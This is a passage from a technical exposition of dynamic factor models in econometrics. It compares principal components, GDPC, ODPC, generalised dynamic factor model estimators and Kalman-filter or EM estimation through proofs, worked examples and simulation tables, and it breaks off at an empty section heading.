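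The eigenvalue condition makes the split into common and idiosyncratic components unique, but these inequalities do not depend on it. The bound applies to every split in which one factor and k lags can produce the first part and the remainder has a small ‖E‖. If two such splits exist, the reconstruction is close to the first part of each, so the two first parts can differ only slightly on average.

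The theorem's average error can still be small when the error in one series is large. In the example from Lippi and colleagues, only series 1 responds to the factor's lag, so assigning that lag to the noise changes the average by only a term of order 1/n. In practice, GDPC with one lag should pick up the delayed response that static principal components miss, because it regresses series 1 on both the estimated factor and its lag.

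Khoo, Dabo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized dynamic functional principal component analysis*, extend GDPC to data in which each observation is a curve. They restate Smucler's theorem with BB′/n converging to any positive definite matrix, not just the identity, which the proof easily allows. They also state that the fit error goes to zero, but their proof takes the bound in step 5, which applies to the square of the largest singular value of E, and applies it to the sum of the squares of all the singular values. In a panel with noise variance 1, that sum is about nT, and the fit error tends to 1.

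### What changes when the component is one-sided

The true factor is not generally a weighted sum of the observed data, so the first step of Smucler's proof does not work for ODPC. Peña and colleagues have to find a substitute among the weighted sums that ODPC allows. They use today's data, weighted by each series' loading on the current factor. Dividing by the sum of the squared loadings gives

f̃ₜ = fₜ + c₁ fₜ₋₁ + … + cₖ fₜ₋ₖ + averaged noise,

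where cₕ is the average product of the loadings on fₜ and fₜ₋ₕ, divided by the average squared loading on fₜ. Under BB′/n → I, every cₕ goes to zero, and so does the averaged noise, because the noise eigenvalues are bounded. One average across series therefore isolates the factor. The analyst does not need to know the loadings. It is enough that such an average exists, because ODPC must fit at least as well.

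From this, Peña and colleagues derive two results for a forecaster who knows all the covariances:

- As n grows, the minimum fit error is at most the average noise variance plus a term that goes to zero.
- If the noise is also uncorrelated across series, and the variances of the series have a common bound, the recovery error goes to zero.

A separate theorem shows that, for fixed n, the estimated weights and loadings approach the set of optimal ones as T grows, provided the data are stationary and ergodic and there is no exact linear relation between a component and its lags. Together these results give a sequential limit, in which T goes to infinity first and n afterwards, but they do not give a rate of convergence.

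Both limitations look removable. The proof uses uncorrelated noise only to show that a single variable cannot be correlated with much of the noise at once. If a variable y has variance 1 and the noise terms are uncorrelated, each with variance at most v, their squared covariances with y add up to at most v. Whether or not the noise terms are correlated, this sum is at most the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance matrix, which Peña and colleagues already assume is bounded. The reconstruction at each date depends on only k₂ + 1 variables, so its average covariance with the noise is at most of order 1/√n, and the recovery result extends to weakly correlated noise.

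The sequential limit is the more awkward restriction. It sends T to infinity first, so it describes only samples in which T is far larger than the number of weights. ODPC has n(k₁ + 1) weights. In the smallest panels that Peña and colleagues simulated, with 50 series, 50 periods and three lags, there were 200 weights for 47 values of the component. A weighted sum of present and past data can then generally reproduce any series of 47 numbers exactly. When it can, the one-sided form does not restrict the component within the sample, and ODPC solves almost the same problem as GDPC.

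The inequality with the excess δ bounds the recovery error when n and T grow together. ODPC can choose the substitute component at any sample size. If that component isolates the factor, its fit error exceeds the average squared noise by at most a term of order 1/n. The recovery error is then at most of order ‖E‖²/(nT) + 1/n, whichever of n and T grows faster. Like the faster rate for GDPC, this result extends the published proofs, and it applies to the exact minimum, which the algorithm may not reach.

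The identity condition is stronger than necessary. It is enough for BB′/n to approach any positive definite matrix, because the loadings on the current factor are then not an exact linear combination of the loadings on the lags, even in the limit. Regressing the current loadings on the lagged ones across series gives residuals that are orthogonal to all the lagged loadings. Using these residuals to weight the series cancels the lags exactly and leaves only fₜ and averaged noise.

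The simulation design of Peña and colleagues with sine, cosine, linear and constant loadings, described in the section on standardisation, needs this correction. As n grows, BB′/n approaches, up to scale,

| | fₜ | fₜ₋₁ | fₜ₋₂ | fₜ₋₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fₜ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.159 | 0 |
| fₜ₋₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| fₜ₋₂ | −0.159 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| fₜ₋₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The average weighted by the current loadings converges to fₜ − 0.32 fₜ₋₂, so the substitute in the published proof does not isolate the factor here. The eigenvalues of the matrix are about 1.28, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.02, all positive, so the corrected average does isolate it. Regressing the sine loadings on the lagged loadings leaves residuals with an average square of 0.196, compared with 0.5 for the sine loadings themselves. With noise variance 1 and sine loadings between −1 and 1, the noise left in the average has a variance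 of 5.1/n, compared with 2/n if the lagged loadings were orthogonal to the sine loadings. The recovery theorem therefore extends to this design, although the substitute component is noisier and a small panel may not be enough.

### How accurate the recovery is in simulations

Smucler compared GDPC with ordinary principal components on simulated panels with a known common component, using 300 replications for each panel size. In one design, the factor followed a moving average process and had one lag in the loadings. In the other, it followed an autoregressive process and had two lags. The coefficients of both processes varied at random between −0.9 and 0.9. The common component and the noise each had an average variance of 1, and both methods used the correct number of lags or static factors.

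The table compares his results for independent noise with simple predictions. For principal components, the prediction is the approximate error formula from the previous section plus 1/T, because the analyst also estimates the mean of each series. For GDPC, the prediction is the number of free parameters divided by nT. That number is the total of T + k component values, n(k + 1) loadings and n intercepts, minus two because the component's mean and variance are fixed.

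| Lags | T | n | GDPC, simulated | GDPC, predicted | Principal components, simulated | Principal components, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0406 | 0.0399 | 0.0508 | 0.0496 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.0353 | 0.0350 | 0.0403 | 0.0398 |
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 0.0338 | 0.0325 | 0.0351 | 0.0349 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 0.0253 | 0.0250 | 0.0353 | 0.0348 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.0217 | 0.0200 | 0.0251 | 0.0249 |
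| 1 | 200 | 400 | 0.0176 | 0.0175 | 0.0201 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.0552 | 0.0500 | 0.0727 | 0.0691 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.0465 | 0.0450 | 0.0562 | 0.0546 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 0.0435 | 0.0425 | 0.0478 | 0.0473 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 0.0319 | 0.0300 | 0.0515 | 0.0496 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 0.0253 | 0.0250 | 0.0357 | 0.0348 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 0.0237 | 0.0225 | 0.0278 | 0.0274 |

The predicted errors are all slightly too low, but they are within about 5% of the simulated errors for principal components and about 10% for GDPC. The largest gaps are mostly in the design with two lags, perhaps because a very persistent factor is hard to distinguish from its own lags.

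For large panels the predictions simplify to (k + 1)/n + (k + 2)/T for principal components and 1/n + (k + 2)/T for GDPC. The first terms differ because principal components estimate each value of the factor k + 1 times, once when it occurs and again each time it returns as a lag, and do not combine these estimates, whereas GDPC does. Whatever the sample length, GDPC's advantage is therefore about k/n, or 0.01 for one lag and 100 series and 0.0025 for one lag and 400 series.

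Smucler also included the one-sided estimator that Forni and colleagues proposed in 2005. Its errors were close to those of principal components, and GDPC had the lowest error of the three in every case.

This comparison is favourable to GDPC because the correct number of lags is known and the loadings satisfy the identity condition exactly. With such loadings, the first ordinary principal component tends to mix the factor and its lags, so the algorithm is less likely to start at a single misaligned lag, where it could get stuck. The simulations don't show how often it would get stuck in a panel where most series react immediately, or where most react late.

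Smucler repeated the experiment with autocorrelated noise, again drawing the coefficients between −0.9 and 0.9. In the design with one lag, this raised the errors of GDPC and principal components by 0.010 to 0.013 for T = 100 and by 0.004 to 0.006 for T = 200, with little dependence on n. Most of the increase probably comes from the estimated means. Averaged over these coefficients, the variance of a noise term's sample mean is about 2.3/T instead of 1/T, which would add 0.013 for T = 100 and 0.006 for T = 200. The loadings are affected less because positive and negative autocorrelation are equally likely in this design, so their effects on the loading errors largely cancel. The effects would not cancel with the positive autocorrelation usual in economic data.

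## What if no finite number of lags is enough?

The methods so far assume either that a series responds to a factor with at most k lags or that a finite number of static factors is enough. A very ordinary model breaks both assumptions. Suppose that one shock uₜ, which is white noise with variance 1, affects every series, and that the effect then fades at a rate specific to the series:

χᵢₜ = αᵢ χᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + uₜ = uₜ + αᵢ uₜ₋₁ + αᵢ² uₜ₋₂ + …,

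where each αᵢ lies between −1 and 1. There is only one dynamic factor, so q = 1. But Wen and Hurvich (2026), in *Long Memory in Intrinsically Dynamic Factor Models*, point out that the model has no static form unless the αᵢ take finitely many values. Each new decay rate weights the past shocks in a way that no combination of the other rates can reproduce. A hundred series with a hundred different rates have common components of rank 100, and r grows without limit as the panel does.

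Cutting the loadings off after k lags loses a share αᵢ²⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ of the common component's variance. With five lags, the loss is 0.02% for a series with αᵢ = 0.5 but 28% for one with αᵢ = 0.9. The second series needs 21 lags to bring the loss below 1%.

Principal components do better than raw lags because they are the combinations of past shocks that explain the most common variance. If a third of the series have αᵢ = 0, a third 0.5 and a third 0.9, the common component has three eigenvalues, of about 2.10n, 0.40n and 0.03n. Two static factors then capture almost 99% of the common variance. More decay rates add more eigenvalues that grow with n, but most of them are small. A finite r can therefore approximate the common component well even when it is not exact, though the forecaster has to estimate another loading for every series each time r goes up by one.

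### One eigenvalue at every frequency

The generalised dynamic factor model (GDFM) puts no limit on the number of lags. Its common component is

χᵢₜ = sum over j = 0, 1, 2, … of Kᵢ(j) εₜ₋ⱼ,

where εₜ contains q uncorrelated white-noise shocks with variance 1, and the squared coefficients of each series have a finite sum. The idiosyncratic component is uncorrelated with the shocks at all leads and lags.

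The model can count shocks instead of static factors because the spectral density turns lags into multiplication. If Γₗ is the autocovariance matrix at lag l, the spectral density at frequency θ is

f(θ) = sum over all l of Γₗ e^(−ιθl),

where ι is the square root of −1 and θ runs from −π to π. Delaying a series by one period multiplies its response at frequency θ by e^(−ιθ), so an infinite sequence of lagged loadings reduces to one complex number at each frequency. In the example with different decay rates, this number is 1/(1 − αᵢe^(−ιθ)). At any single frequency the example is a one-factor static model, and the spectral density of the common component has rank 1.

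Its only nonzero eigenvalue is the sum, across series, of the squared absolute values of these numbers. For the three groups above, this eigenvalue is 35n at frequency zero, which represents the slowest movements, and 0.57n at frequency π, which represents movements that reverse every period. The common component is much easier to see at low frequencies, but its eigenvalue grows in proportion to n at every frequency.

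The GDFM requires the q-th largest eigenvalue of the observed series' spectral density matrix to grow without limit at almost every frequency as series are added, while the (q + 1)-th stays below a fixed bound. "Almost every" allows isolated exceptions. For example, if every common component is εₜ − εₜ₋₁, the common eigenvalue for n series is n(2 − 2 cos θ), which is zero at frequency zero and diverges at every other frequency.

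Mario Forni and Marco Lippi proved in 2001 that this condition holds if and only if the panel has a GDFM with q shocks. In Gersing and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, q and both components are unique, and the common component is the projection of each series on whatever does not vanish under dynamic averaging. A dynamic average is a weighted sum across series and across past, present and future periods, where the sum of the squared weights goes to zero.

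### Three parts instead of two

An average across series at a single date is a dynamic average that gives other dates zero weight. Whatever survives static averaging therefore survives dynamic averaging too. Gersing and colleagues use this to combine the static and dynamic splits:

xᵢₜ = Cᵢₜ + wᵢₜ + eᵢₜ.

Here Cᵢₜ is the static common component, wᵢₜ is the weak common component, and eᵢₜ is the idiosyncratic component of the GDFM. The weak common component comes from the common shocks but averages out across series at any one date, so it is part of the idiosyncratic component in the static model and part of the common component in the GDFM. The decomposition is unique, and its three terms are uncorrelated within a period. eᵢₜ is also uncorrelated with the other two at all leads and lags.

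The weak component is zero if the whole panel is white noise, because the spectral density then equals the covariance matrix at every frequency. It is also zero if a finite number of static factors drives the dynamic common component and all of them are pervasive. Gersing and colleagues consider this second condition restrictive, since the effects of a shock plausibly taper off at longer lags and only a few series may still respond at the longest ones.

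Adding static principal components does not recover a weak common component. Its eigenvalues in the covariance matrix stay bounded as n grows, so principal components cannot separate it reliably from noise. In the example with different decay rates, each extra component does recover a little more of χ if the rates are spread over a range throughout the panel, because every additional static factor is then pervasive.

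The most extreme case is the earlier example, χᵢₜ = εₜ₋ᵢ₊₁, in which each series repeats the previous one a period later. Its first three common components are as follows.

| Series | Date t | Date t + 1 | Date t + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | εₜ | εₜ₊₁ | εₜ₊₂ |
| 2 | εₜ₋₁ | εₜ | εₜ₊₁ |
| 3 | εₜ₋₂ | εₜ₋₁ | εₜ |

Every column contains different shocks, which are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, and its largest eigenvalue is 1 for any n. The static condition then gives r = 0, so the static common component is zero and the weak common component equals χ.

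The spectral density matrix, by contrast, has rank 1, because its entry in row i and column j is e^(ιθ(j−i)), which makes each row a multiple of the first. Its diagonal entries all equal 1, so its only nonzero eigenvalue equals their sum, n. This eigenvalue diverges at every frequency as n grows, so q = 1. A dynamic average along the diagonal of the table collects the same shock from every series. If the noise is independent with variance 1, this average equals εₜ plus an error with variance 1/n.

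Many papers assume that there are at least as many static factors as dynamic ones. This example violates that assumption, though Gersing and colleagues call the example peculiar and accept the assumption as reasonable for real data.

### The estimator of 2000

The original estimator, from the paper of 2000 by Forni and colleagues, uses Brillinger's dynamic principal components, which come from an eigenvector calculation at each frequency. Gersing and colleagues set it out in steps:

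1. Compute the sample autocovariance matrices up to some lag B. Give less weight to longer lags, for example with Bartlett weights, which fall in a straight line from 1 at lag zero to 0 at lag B. Add the matrices up as in the formula for f(θ), at 2B + 1 equally spaced frequencies.
2. At each frequency, find the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Form the n × n matrix that projects on them, which is the counterpart of V̂V̂′ in the static method.
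3. Transform these projection matrices back from frequencies to lags. The result is a set of weight matrices D(l), one for each lead or lag l.
4. Estimate the common components as the sum of D(l)xₜ₋ₗ over l from −M to M.

With T = 480 months of data, setting B near the cube root of T gives 8 lags and 17 frequencies, and setting M near the natural logarithm of T gives a filter that extends 6 months in each direction.

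A simple panel shows what the filter does. Let the factor fₜ be white noise with variance 1, and suppose that half the series respond to it at once and half respond one month later. All noise terms are independent with variance 1. In a large panel, the filter's estimate for an early series is

(1/n) × (sum of the early series at t + sum of the late series at t + 1).

The average uses all n series, so the error variance is 1/n. Static principal components estimate fₜ and fₜ₋₁ separately, each from half the panel, so each estimate has an error variance of 2/n.

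### The missing future

In the last month of the sample, T, the late series at T + 1 are not available. Wen and Hurvich's version of the estimator drops such terms, which here leaves ½f_T, half the correct value, plus a little noise. With 100 series, the estimate's mean squared error is 0.255, compared with 0.01 in the middle of the sample. Adding series does not help, because half of f_T is missing however many series there are. A forecaster needs f_T more than any other value, because it is also next month's common component for all the late series.

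The problem here lies in the filter, since the data up to T contain enough information. Averaging only the early series gives f_T with an error variance of 2/n. The same is true of the example with different decay rates. Subtracting αᵢ times last month's value from each series gives

xᵢₜ − αᵢ xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ = uₜ + eᵢₜ − αᵢ eᵢ,ₜ₋₁,

so that every series now contains the same shock with a loading of 1. With the three decay rates used earlier, the average of these differences has an error variance of about 1.35/n, and it involves no future data.

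Gersing (2025), in *On the Existence of One-Sided Representations for the Generalised Dynamic Factor Model*, generalises this argument. He divides the panel into blocks of at least q series, inverts each block's filter to isolate the shocks, and averages across blocks to remove the noise. The common component then depends only on present and past data. The proof requires that the common component cannot be predicted indefinitely far ahead and that infinitely many blocks reveal the current shocks without future data.

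The panel in which each series repeats the previous one does not meet the second requirement. Only series 1 contains ε_T at date T, so with noise variance 1 the best linear estimate of ε_T has a mean squared error of ½ for any n. The shock from nine months earlier has reached ten series, so the mean squared error of its estimate is 1/11. The perfect predictability of series 2 onwards therefore applies only to the common components. A forecaster who sees noisy data cannot predict series 2 nearly as well.

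### One-sided estimators

In 2005 Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Reichlin proposed a one-sided estimator that uses the spectral density only to estimate the covariances of the common and idiosyncratic components. It then finds the weighted sums of current data in which the common part is largest relative to the idiosyncratic part. Gersing notes that this solution assumes a static factor structure whose factors follow a VAR. This assumption rules out models with infinitely many decay rates.

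Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Paolo Zaffaroni removed that restriction in papers published in 2015 and 2017. They assume that each series' response to a shock is a ratio of two finite polynomials in L, such as 1/(1 − αᵢL), where L shifts a series back one period. For almost all parameter values, any q + 1 common components then follow a VAR with a finite number of lags, driven by only q shocks.

The extra series is what keeps the number of lags finite. If χ₁ₜ = εₜ + 0.5εₜ₋₁, predicting χ₁ from its own past requires infinitely many lags. Paired with χ₂ₜ = εₜ, it requires one:

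χ₁ₜ = 0.5 χ₂,ₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

Barigozzi, Hallin and colleagues (2021), in *Inferential Theory for Generalized Dynamic Factor Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Estimate the spectral density as before, and keep the part due to the q largest eigenvalues at each frequency. Transform it back to obtain the autocovariances of the common components.
2. Divide the series into blocks of q + 1, and use these autocovariances to estimate a small VAR for each block.
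3. Apply the estimated VARs to the observed data. Each filtered series is then a static combination of the q current shocks plus noise.
4. Extract the shocks by static principal components, and reverse the filters to recover the common components.

With 100 series, one shock and one lag, the procedure estimates 50 VARs with 4 coefficients each, or 200 coefficients in total. A VAR for the whole panel would have 10,000. The division into blocks is arbitrary but affects the estimates, so researchers usually repeat the calculation with the series in different orders and average the results. A few orderings are normally enough. The procedure also inverts each block's covariance matrix, which may be nearly singular. In the example with different decay rates, two series with the same αᵢ have identical common components, so a block containing both has a singular covariance matrix.

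Gersing (2026), in *A Distributed Lag Approach to the Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, works entirely in the time domain. He extracts r static factors by principal components, regresses each series on these factors and p of their lags, and uses the fitted value as the estimate of χᵢₜ. The method doesn't require an estimate of q, but it assumes that r and p are finite and that the factors are uncorrelated with the idiosyncratic components at all leads and lags.

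One of his examples shows why lags of the factors can recover a weak common component. Series 1 has the common component εₜ, and every other series has εₜ − 0.5εₜ₋₁. The only static factor is Fₜ = εₜ − 0.5εₜ₋₁, and the static common component of series 1 is 0.8Fₜ, which misses 20% of its common variance. But

εₜ = Fₜ + 0.5Fₜ₋₁ + 0.25Fₜ₋₂ + …,

so a regression on Fₜ and two lags misses less than 2%. The lagged factors are easy to estimate because almost every series loads on the factor when it is current. Only their effect is confined to one series.

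The approach fails if the coefficient is 3 instead of 0.5. The weights on past values of F then grow instead of shrinking toward zero, and no regression on present and past factors explains more than one-ninth of the variance of εₜ. Future values of F can be used to recover εₜ, so the two-sided estimator works in the middle of the sample, but a forecaster at the end has only the noisy value of series 1. Gersing considers this case highly special because almost all the series must share the same coefficient. If many others had a coefficient of 2, there would be a second static factor, and three times that factor minus twice the first would equal εₜ exactly.

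In three panels of euro-area data, he finds sizeable weak common components in several important series, including total hours worked in the euro area and industrial production in France. A forecaster can easily check for them by seeing whether lags of the static factors improve the fit.

### How fast the errors fall

The GDFM estimators are more general but converge more slowly in T, because a spectral density is harder to estimate than a covariance matrix. Raising the truncation lag B reduces the bias from discarding longer autocovariances but increases the sampling error. With Bartlett weights, the bias is of order 1/B and the sampling error √(B/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting B to T^⅓ makes both of order T^(−⅓). Smoother weights reduce the bias to order 1/B², which improves the best rate to T^(−⅖).

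The table shows the part of the error that depends on T, for one series at one date, without constants or logarithms. All the methods also have an error of order 1/√n.

| Method | Order in T | Value for T = 480 | Increase in T that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static principal components, distributed lags | T^(−½) | 0.046 | 4 times |
| GDFM with smoother weights | T^(−⅖) | 0.085 | 5.7 times |
| GDFM with Bartlett weights | T^(−⅓) | 0.128 | 8 times |

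Gersing and colleagues prove the GDFM rates for both the estimator of 2000 and the one-sided estimator of 2017. The rates for the 2000 estimator apply only to dates at least M periods from either end of the sample. The one-sided estimator reaches the last period, but it requires the shocks to have more than four finite moments, because the autocovariances of all the blocks must be accurate at once. Static principal components converge faster, but only to the static common component. If the weak component is not zero, their error as estimates of χ eventually stops falling.

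These rates also depend on how the analysis treats M. The exact two-sided filter generally extends infinitely far in both directions, and cutting it off at M leaves a truncation error. Wen and Hurvich argue that the rates Forni and colleagues published in 2004 omit this error and are therefore faster than the proof justifies. Gersing and colleagues also call those rates incomplete.

The bound that Wen and Hurvich derive instead has three terms. For data without long memory they are of order

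1/√n, √n × M × δ and √n × log M / M,

where δ is the error in the spectral density. The second term grows with M because a longer filter contains more estimated weights, and the third is the truncation error. The best choice under their bound makes δ about T^(−½) and M about T^¼, which leaves an error of order √n/T^¼. The bound then goes to zero only if T grows faster than n². For 100 series, that suggests something like 10,000 months.

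Gersing and colleagues reach a much better rate by assuming that the weights of the exact filter decline geometrically. A cut-off proportional to log T is then enough, and the factor √n disappears. The assumption is plausible when shocks die out quickly, but the constant in front of log T matters. If the weights shrink by a tenth each month, a filter that stops after 6 months omits weights as large as 48% of the central one.

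Wen and Hurvich mainly aim to allow for long memory, which makes the spectral density infinite at frequency zero. The block VARs of 2015 and 2017 exclude such series, but the estimator of 2000 does not. If all series have the same memory parameter d, below 0.5, T must still grow faster than n². If the largest d is 0.2 and the parameters differ across series by up to 0.05, T must grow faster than about n^6.3 under their bound. Wen and Hurvich call their results for this case conservative, and the formula supports this. As the differences between series shrink to zero, the required power falls only to about 4.3, then drops to 2 when the parameters are exactly equal, which seems to be due to the proof rather than the estimator.

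Their simulation results are also more encouraging than their bound. The simulations use one shock, a different decay rate for each series, and long memory with d = 0.4. The table gives the total squared error as a share of the total squared common component.

| n | T | Static principal components | Dynamic principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.683 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.736 | 0.026 |
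| 200 | 100 | 0.765 | 0.068 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.832 | 0.031 |

For T = 800, increasing the panel from 20 to 200 series raises the error of dynamic principal components by about a fifth. The bound on the squared error would rise tenfold for a given filter because of the factor √n. Wen and Hurvich write that they do not yet have a clear intuition for why M has to appear in the analysis.

The poor results for static principal components are harder to interpret because the description of the experiment omits both the number of static components and the range of decay rates. In the three-group example without long memory, one static component would miss 17% of the common variance and two would miss about 1%, so having infinitely many static factors does not by itself produce errors as large as 80%.

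### Confidence intervals

Constructing a confidence interval requires the estimator's distribution as well as its error rate. Bai's distribution theory for static principal components assumes that the input series are observed, but in the one-sided GDFM estimator those series have already passed through estimated filters. Barigozzi and colleagues (2024) account for this step and derive approximate normal distributions for the shocks, the loadings, the common components and the responses of each series to a shock.

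They use only some of the series in the last step so that the filter error doesn't distort the distribution. After finding the eigenvectors from the whole panel, they estimate the shocks at each date by regressing the filtered values of n̄ series on their estimated loadings. Averaging over n̄ series leaves noise of order 1/√n̄. If n̄ is small enough, this noise is much larger than the filter error, and the usual normal approximation applies. With smoother weights, n̄ has to be small compared with both n and T^⅘, which is about 140 when T = 480.

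In the limit, this loses almost no precision, because n̄ can grow nearly as fast as those bounds allow. But in a panel of 100 series, using only 25 doubles the standard error of the estimated shocks.

Gersing's distributed-lag method can use the whole panel. He shows that its error is approximately normal, with a variance that has a 1/n part from the estimated factors and a 1/T part from the regression coefficients, as in Bai's formula. The result requires both √n/T and √T/n to go to zero. It allows the variance of the noise to change over time, which Barigozzi and colleagues rule out by assuming that the panel is strictly stationary.

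## What does modelling the factors' own dynamics add?

Principal components estimate each month's factors from that month's data alone. Shuffling the months would reorder the estimates without changing their values. The method therefore ignores useful information when a factor is persistent, because last month's value then predicts this month's well. State-space models use that information by adding an equation for how the factors evolve.

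### Two equations

The model is

xₜ = ΛFₜ + eₜ,

Fₜ = AFₜ₋₁ + Huₜ.

The first line, the measurement equation, is the static factor model from the earlier sections. The second line is a VAR for the r factors. A is an r × r matrix of coefficients, uₜ holds q uncorrelated shocks with variance 1, and the matrix H determines how these shocks affect the factors. The VAR can include more lags. It stays small because it covers only the factors. With four factors and one lag, A has 16 coefficients, however many series there are.

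The second equation can also restore the link between a factor and its lag. If fₜ is white noise and the static factors are F₁ₜ = fₜ and F₂ₜ = fₜ₋₁, it reads

F₁ₜ = uₜ,

F₂ₜ = F₁,ₜ₋₁.

There are two static factors but only one shock, so q is smaller than r.

### This month's data against the past

Suppose that every series equals one factor plus independent noise of variance 1. The factor has variance 1 and follows fₜ = 0.9fₜ₋₁ plus a shock, which must then have variance 0.19. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, goes through the sample one month at a time. With known parameters, it works as follows:

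1. Multiply last month's estimate by 0.9 to get a forecast. Its error variance, P, is 0.81 times last month's error variance plus 0.19.
2. Average this month's n series. The average equals the factor plus noise with variance 1/n.
3. Combine the two, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance.

The precisions add, so the new estimate has error variance 1/(n + 1/P). After a few months P settles at a constant. Barigozzi (2023), in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of High-Dimensional Factor Models*, writes the one-factor filter in this form, as a weighted average of its own past and the current cross-section.

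With 10 series, the weight on the current data is 0.71. If last month's estimate was −1 and this month's average is −2, the forecast for this month is −0.9 and the new estimate is −1.68. With 100 series, the weight is 0.95 and the new estimate is −1.95.

The Kalman smoother then goes back through the sample and revises each estimate using later data. With 10 series, the estimate of −1.68 implies a forecast of −1.52 for the following month. If the smoothed estimate for that following month turns out to be −2.5, the smoother moves this month's estimate by 0.26 times the difference, to −1.94. The last month has no later data, so the smoother and the filter give the same estimate.

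The table gives the error variance of the estimated factor, where a is the correlation between successive factor values.

| a | n | Weight on current data | Best estimate from current data alone | Filter | Smoother, mid-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.167 | 0.118 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.0092 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.0099 | 0.0073 | 0.0058 |

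The formula 1/(n + 1/P) shows why the gain shrinks as the panel grows. Using the past has the same effect as adding 1/P series. P cannot fall below the variance of the shock, which is 0.19 when a = 0.9, so the past is then equivalent to at most about five extra series (1/0.19). Five more series help a great deal in a panel of five but very little in a panel of a hundred. A more persistent factor has smaller shocks, and when a = 0.99 the past can be equivalent to as many as 50 series.

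Noisy data have the same effect as a small panel, because the precision of the average is n divided by the noise variance. A hundred series with noise variance 10 are as informative as ten with noise variance 1, so the second row of the table applies to them too.

The limit of five series does not apply when there are fewer shocks than static factors. In the example with F₂ₜ = F₁,ₜ₋₁, the forecast of F₂ₜ is last month's estimate of F₁, and its only error is the error in that estimate. If the squared loadings on each factor average 1 and the products of each series' two loadings average 0, this error has a variance of about 1/n, as does the error in an estimate of F₂ₜ from current data. Combining the forecast with that estimate halves the error variance for any n. The smoother does the same for F₁ₜ, and GDPC has the same advantage.

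### From two steps to the EM algorithm

In practice the parameters are unknown. The two-step estimator that Catherine Doz, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin proposed in 2011 takes them from principal components:

1. Estimate the loadings and factors by principal components, the noise variances from the residuals, and A and H by fitting a VAR to the estimated factors.
2. Treat these parameters as known and run the Kalman smoother to get new factors.

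The procedure is quick, but it never uses the improved factors to re-estimate the loadings, and Barigozzi warns that this may reduce accuracy somewhat in finite samples.

Maximum likelihood instead looks for the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. For 100 series, four factors and four shocks there are 532 parameters, and no formula gives the best values. If the factors were observed, however, ordinary regressions would be enough. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm exploits this by alternating between the factors and the parameters:

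1. Start from the same principal components estimates as the two-step method.
2. In the E-step, run the smoother with the current parameters. Keep the estimated factors, their error variances and the covariances between errors in successive months.
3. In the M-step, regress each series on the smoothed factors to get new loadings, and update the noise variances, A and H in a similar way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood almost stops rising, then run the smoother once more.

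The first E-step reproduces the two-step estimator, and later rounds supply the missing feedback.

A smoothed factor varies less than the true one, so the M-step regressions add the smoother's error variance to the squared factor estimates. In the example with a = 0.9, leaving out this correction would overstate every loading by about 6% with 10 series and 1% with 100.

No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum. In *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference of Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, Barigozzi and Luciani (2020) prove that if the algorithm starts from principal components, the errors from stopping early or at a local maximum become negligible in large panels. They applied it to 103 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2018, with six static factors and four shocks. It met a loose stopping rule after 16 rounds and a strict one after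 101, though the likelihood barely changed after the 16th.

### Why a false assumption about the noise does little harm

The likelihood in these calculations treats the noise as uncorrelated across series and over time. For 100 series, this leaves 100 noise variances to estimate instead of 5,050 variances and covariances. The assumption is false in an approximate factor model, which is why the method is called *quasi*-maximum likelihood. But it affects only the weights the estimator gives to the data, and noise that is weakly correlated across series still averages out when those weights are slightly wrong.

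If the noise in the earlier panel of 10 series with a = 0.9 has a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, the average of the series has a noise variance of 0.15, but the filter uses 0.10. The filter therefore gives the current data a weight of 0.71, when the best weight is 0.64. Its error variance is 0.098, only 2% above the lowest possible value of 0.096. With 100 series, the excess is under 1%.

Barigozzi and Luciani measure the error by squaring the noise covariances that the model ignores, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by n, the number of series. When the noise is correlated in pairs, this measure equals 0.5/√n, or 0.05 for 100 series. It goes to zero as n grows whenever the eigenvalues of the noise covariance matrix are bounded. Correlation across series matters even less for the loadings, because the M-step estimates them one series at a time.

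The standard errors are less robust. In the example with 10 series, the filter gives an error variance of 0.071 when the true value is 0.098, and in larger panels the understatement approaches one-third. Barigozzi and Luciani therefore propose standard errors that allow for correlated noise. In their simulations with four shocks and correlated noise, even the uncorrected standard errors were fairly accurate. For n = T = 100, the errors in the common component were about 9% larger than the uncorrected standard errors implied. However, Barigozzi and Luciani drew the loadings independently around zero, so the effects of correlated noise on the estimated factors tend to cancel. These effects would not cancel if most loadings had the same sign.

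Persistent noise can reduce the filter's accuracy more in a small panel. The filter combines data from different months by assuming that the noise is independent from month to month. Suppose there are five series whose noise is as persistent as the factor, both with a month-to-month correlation of 0.9. Past data then can't help to separate the noise from the factor, so the best estimate uses only the current month and has an error variance of 0.167. The filter still uses past data, which raises its error variance to 0.198, although the variance it calculates is only 0.118.

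One remedy is to treat persistent idiosyncratic components as additional unobserved variables, each with its own autoregression. Forecasters often do this, but the theory behind it is incomplete. Barigozzi and Luciani argue informally that the number of such components must grow more slowly than n, and that recovering them consistently also requires some correlation between them.

### The rate and the comparison with principal components

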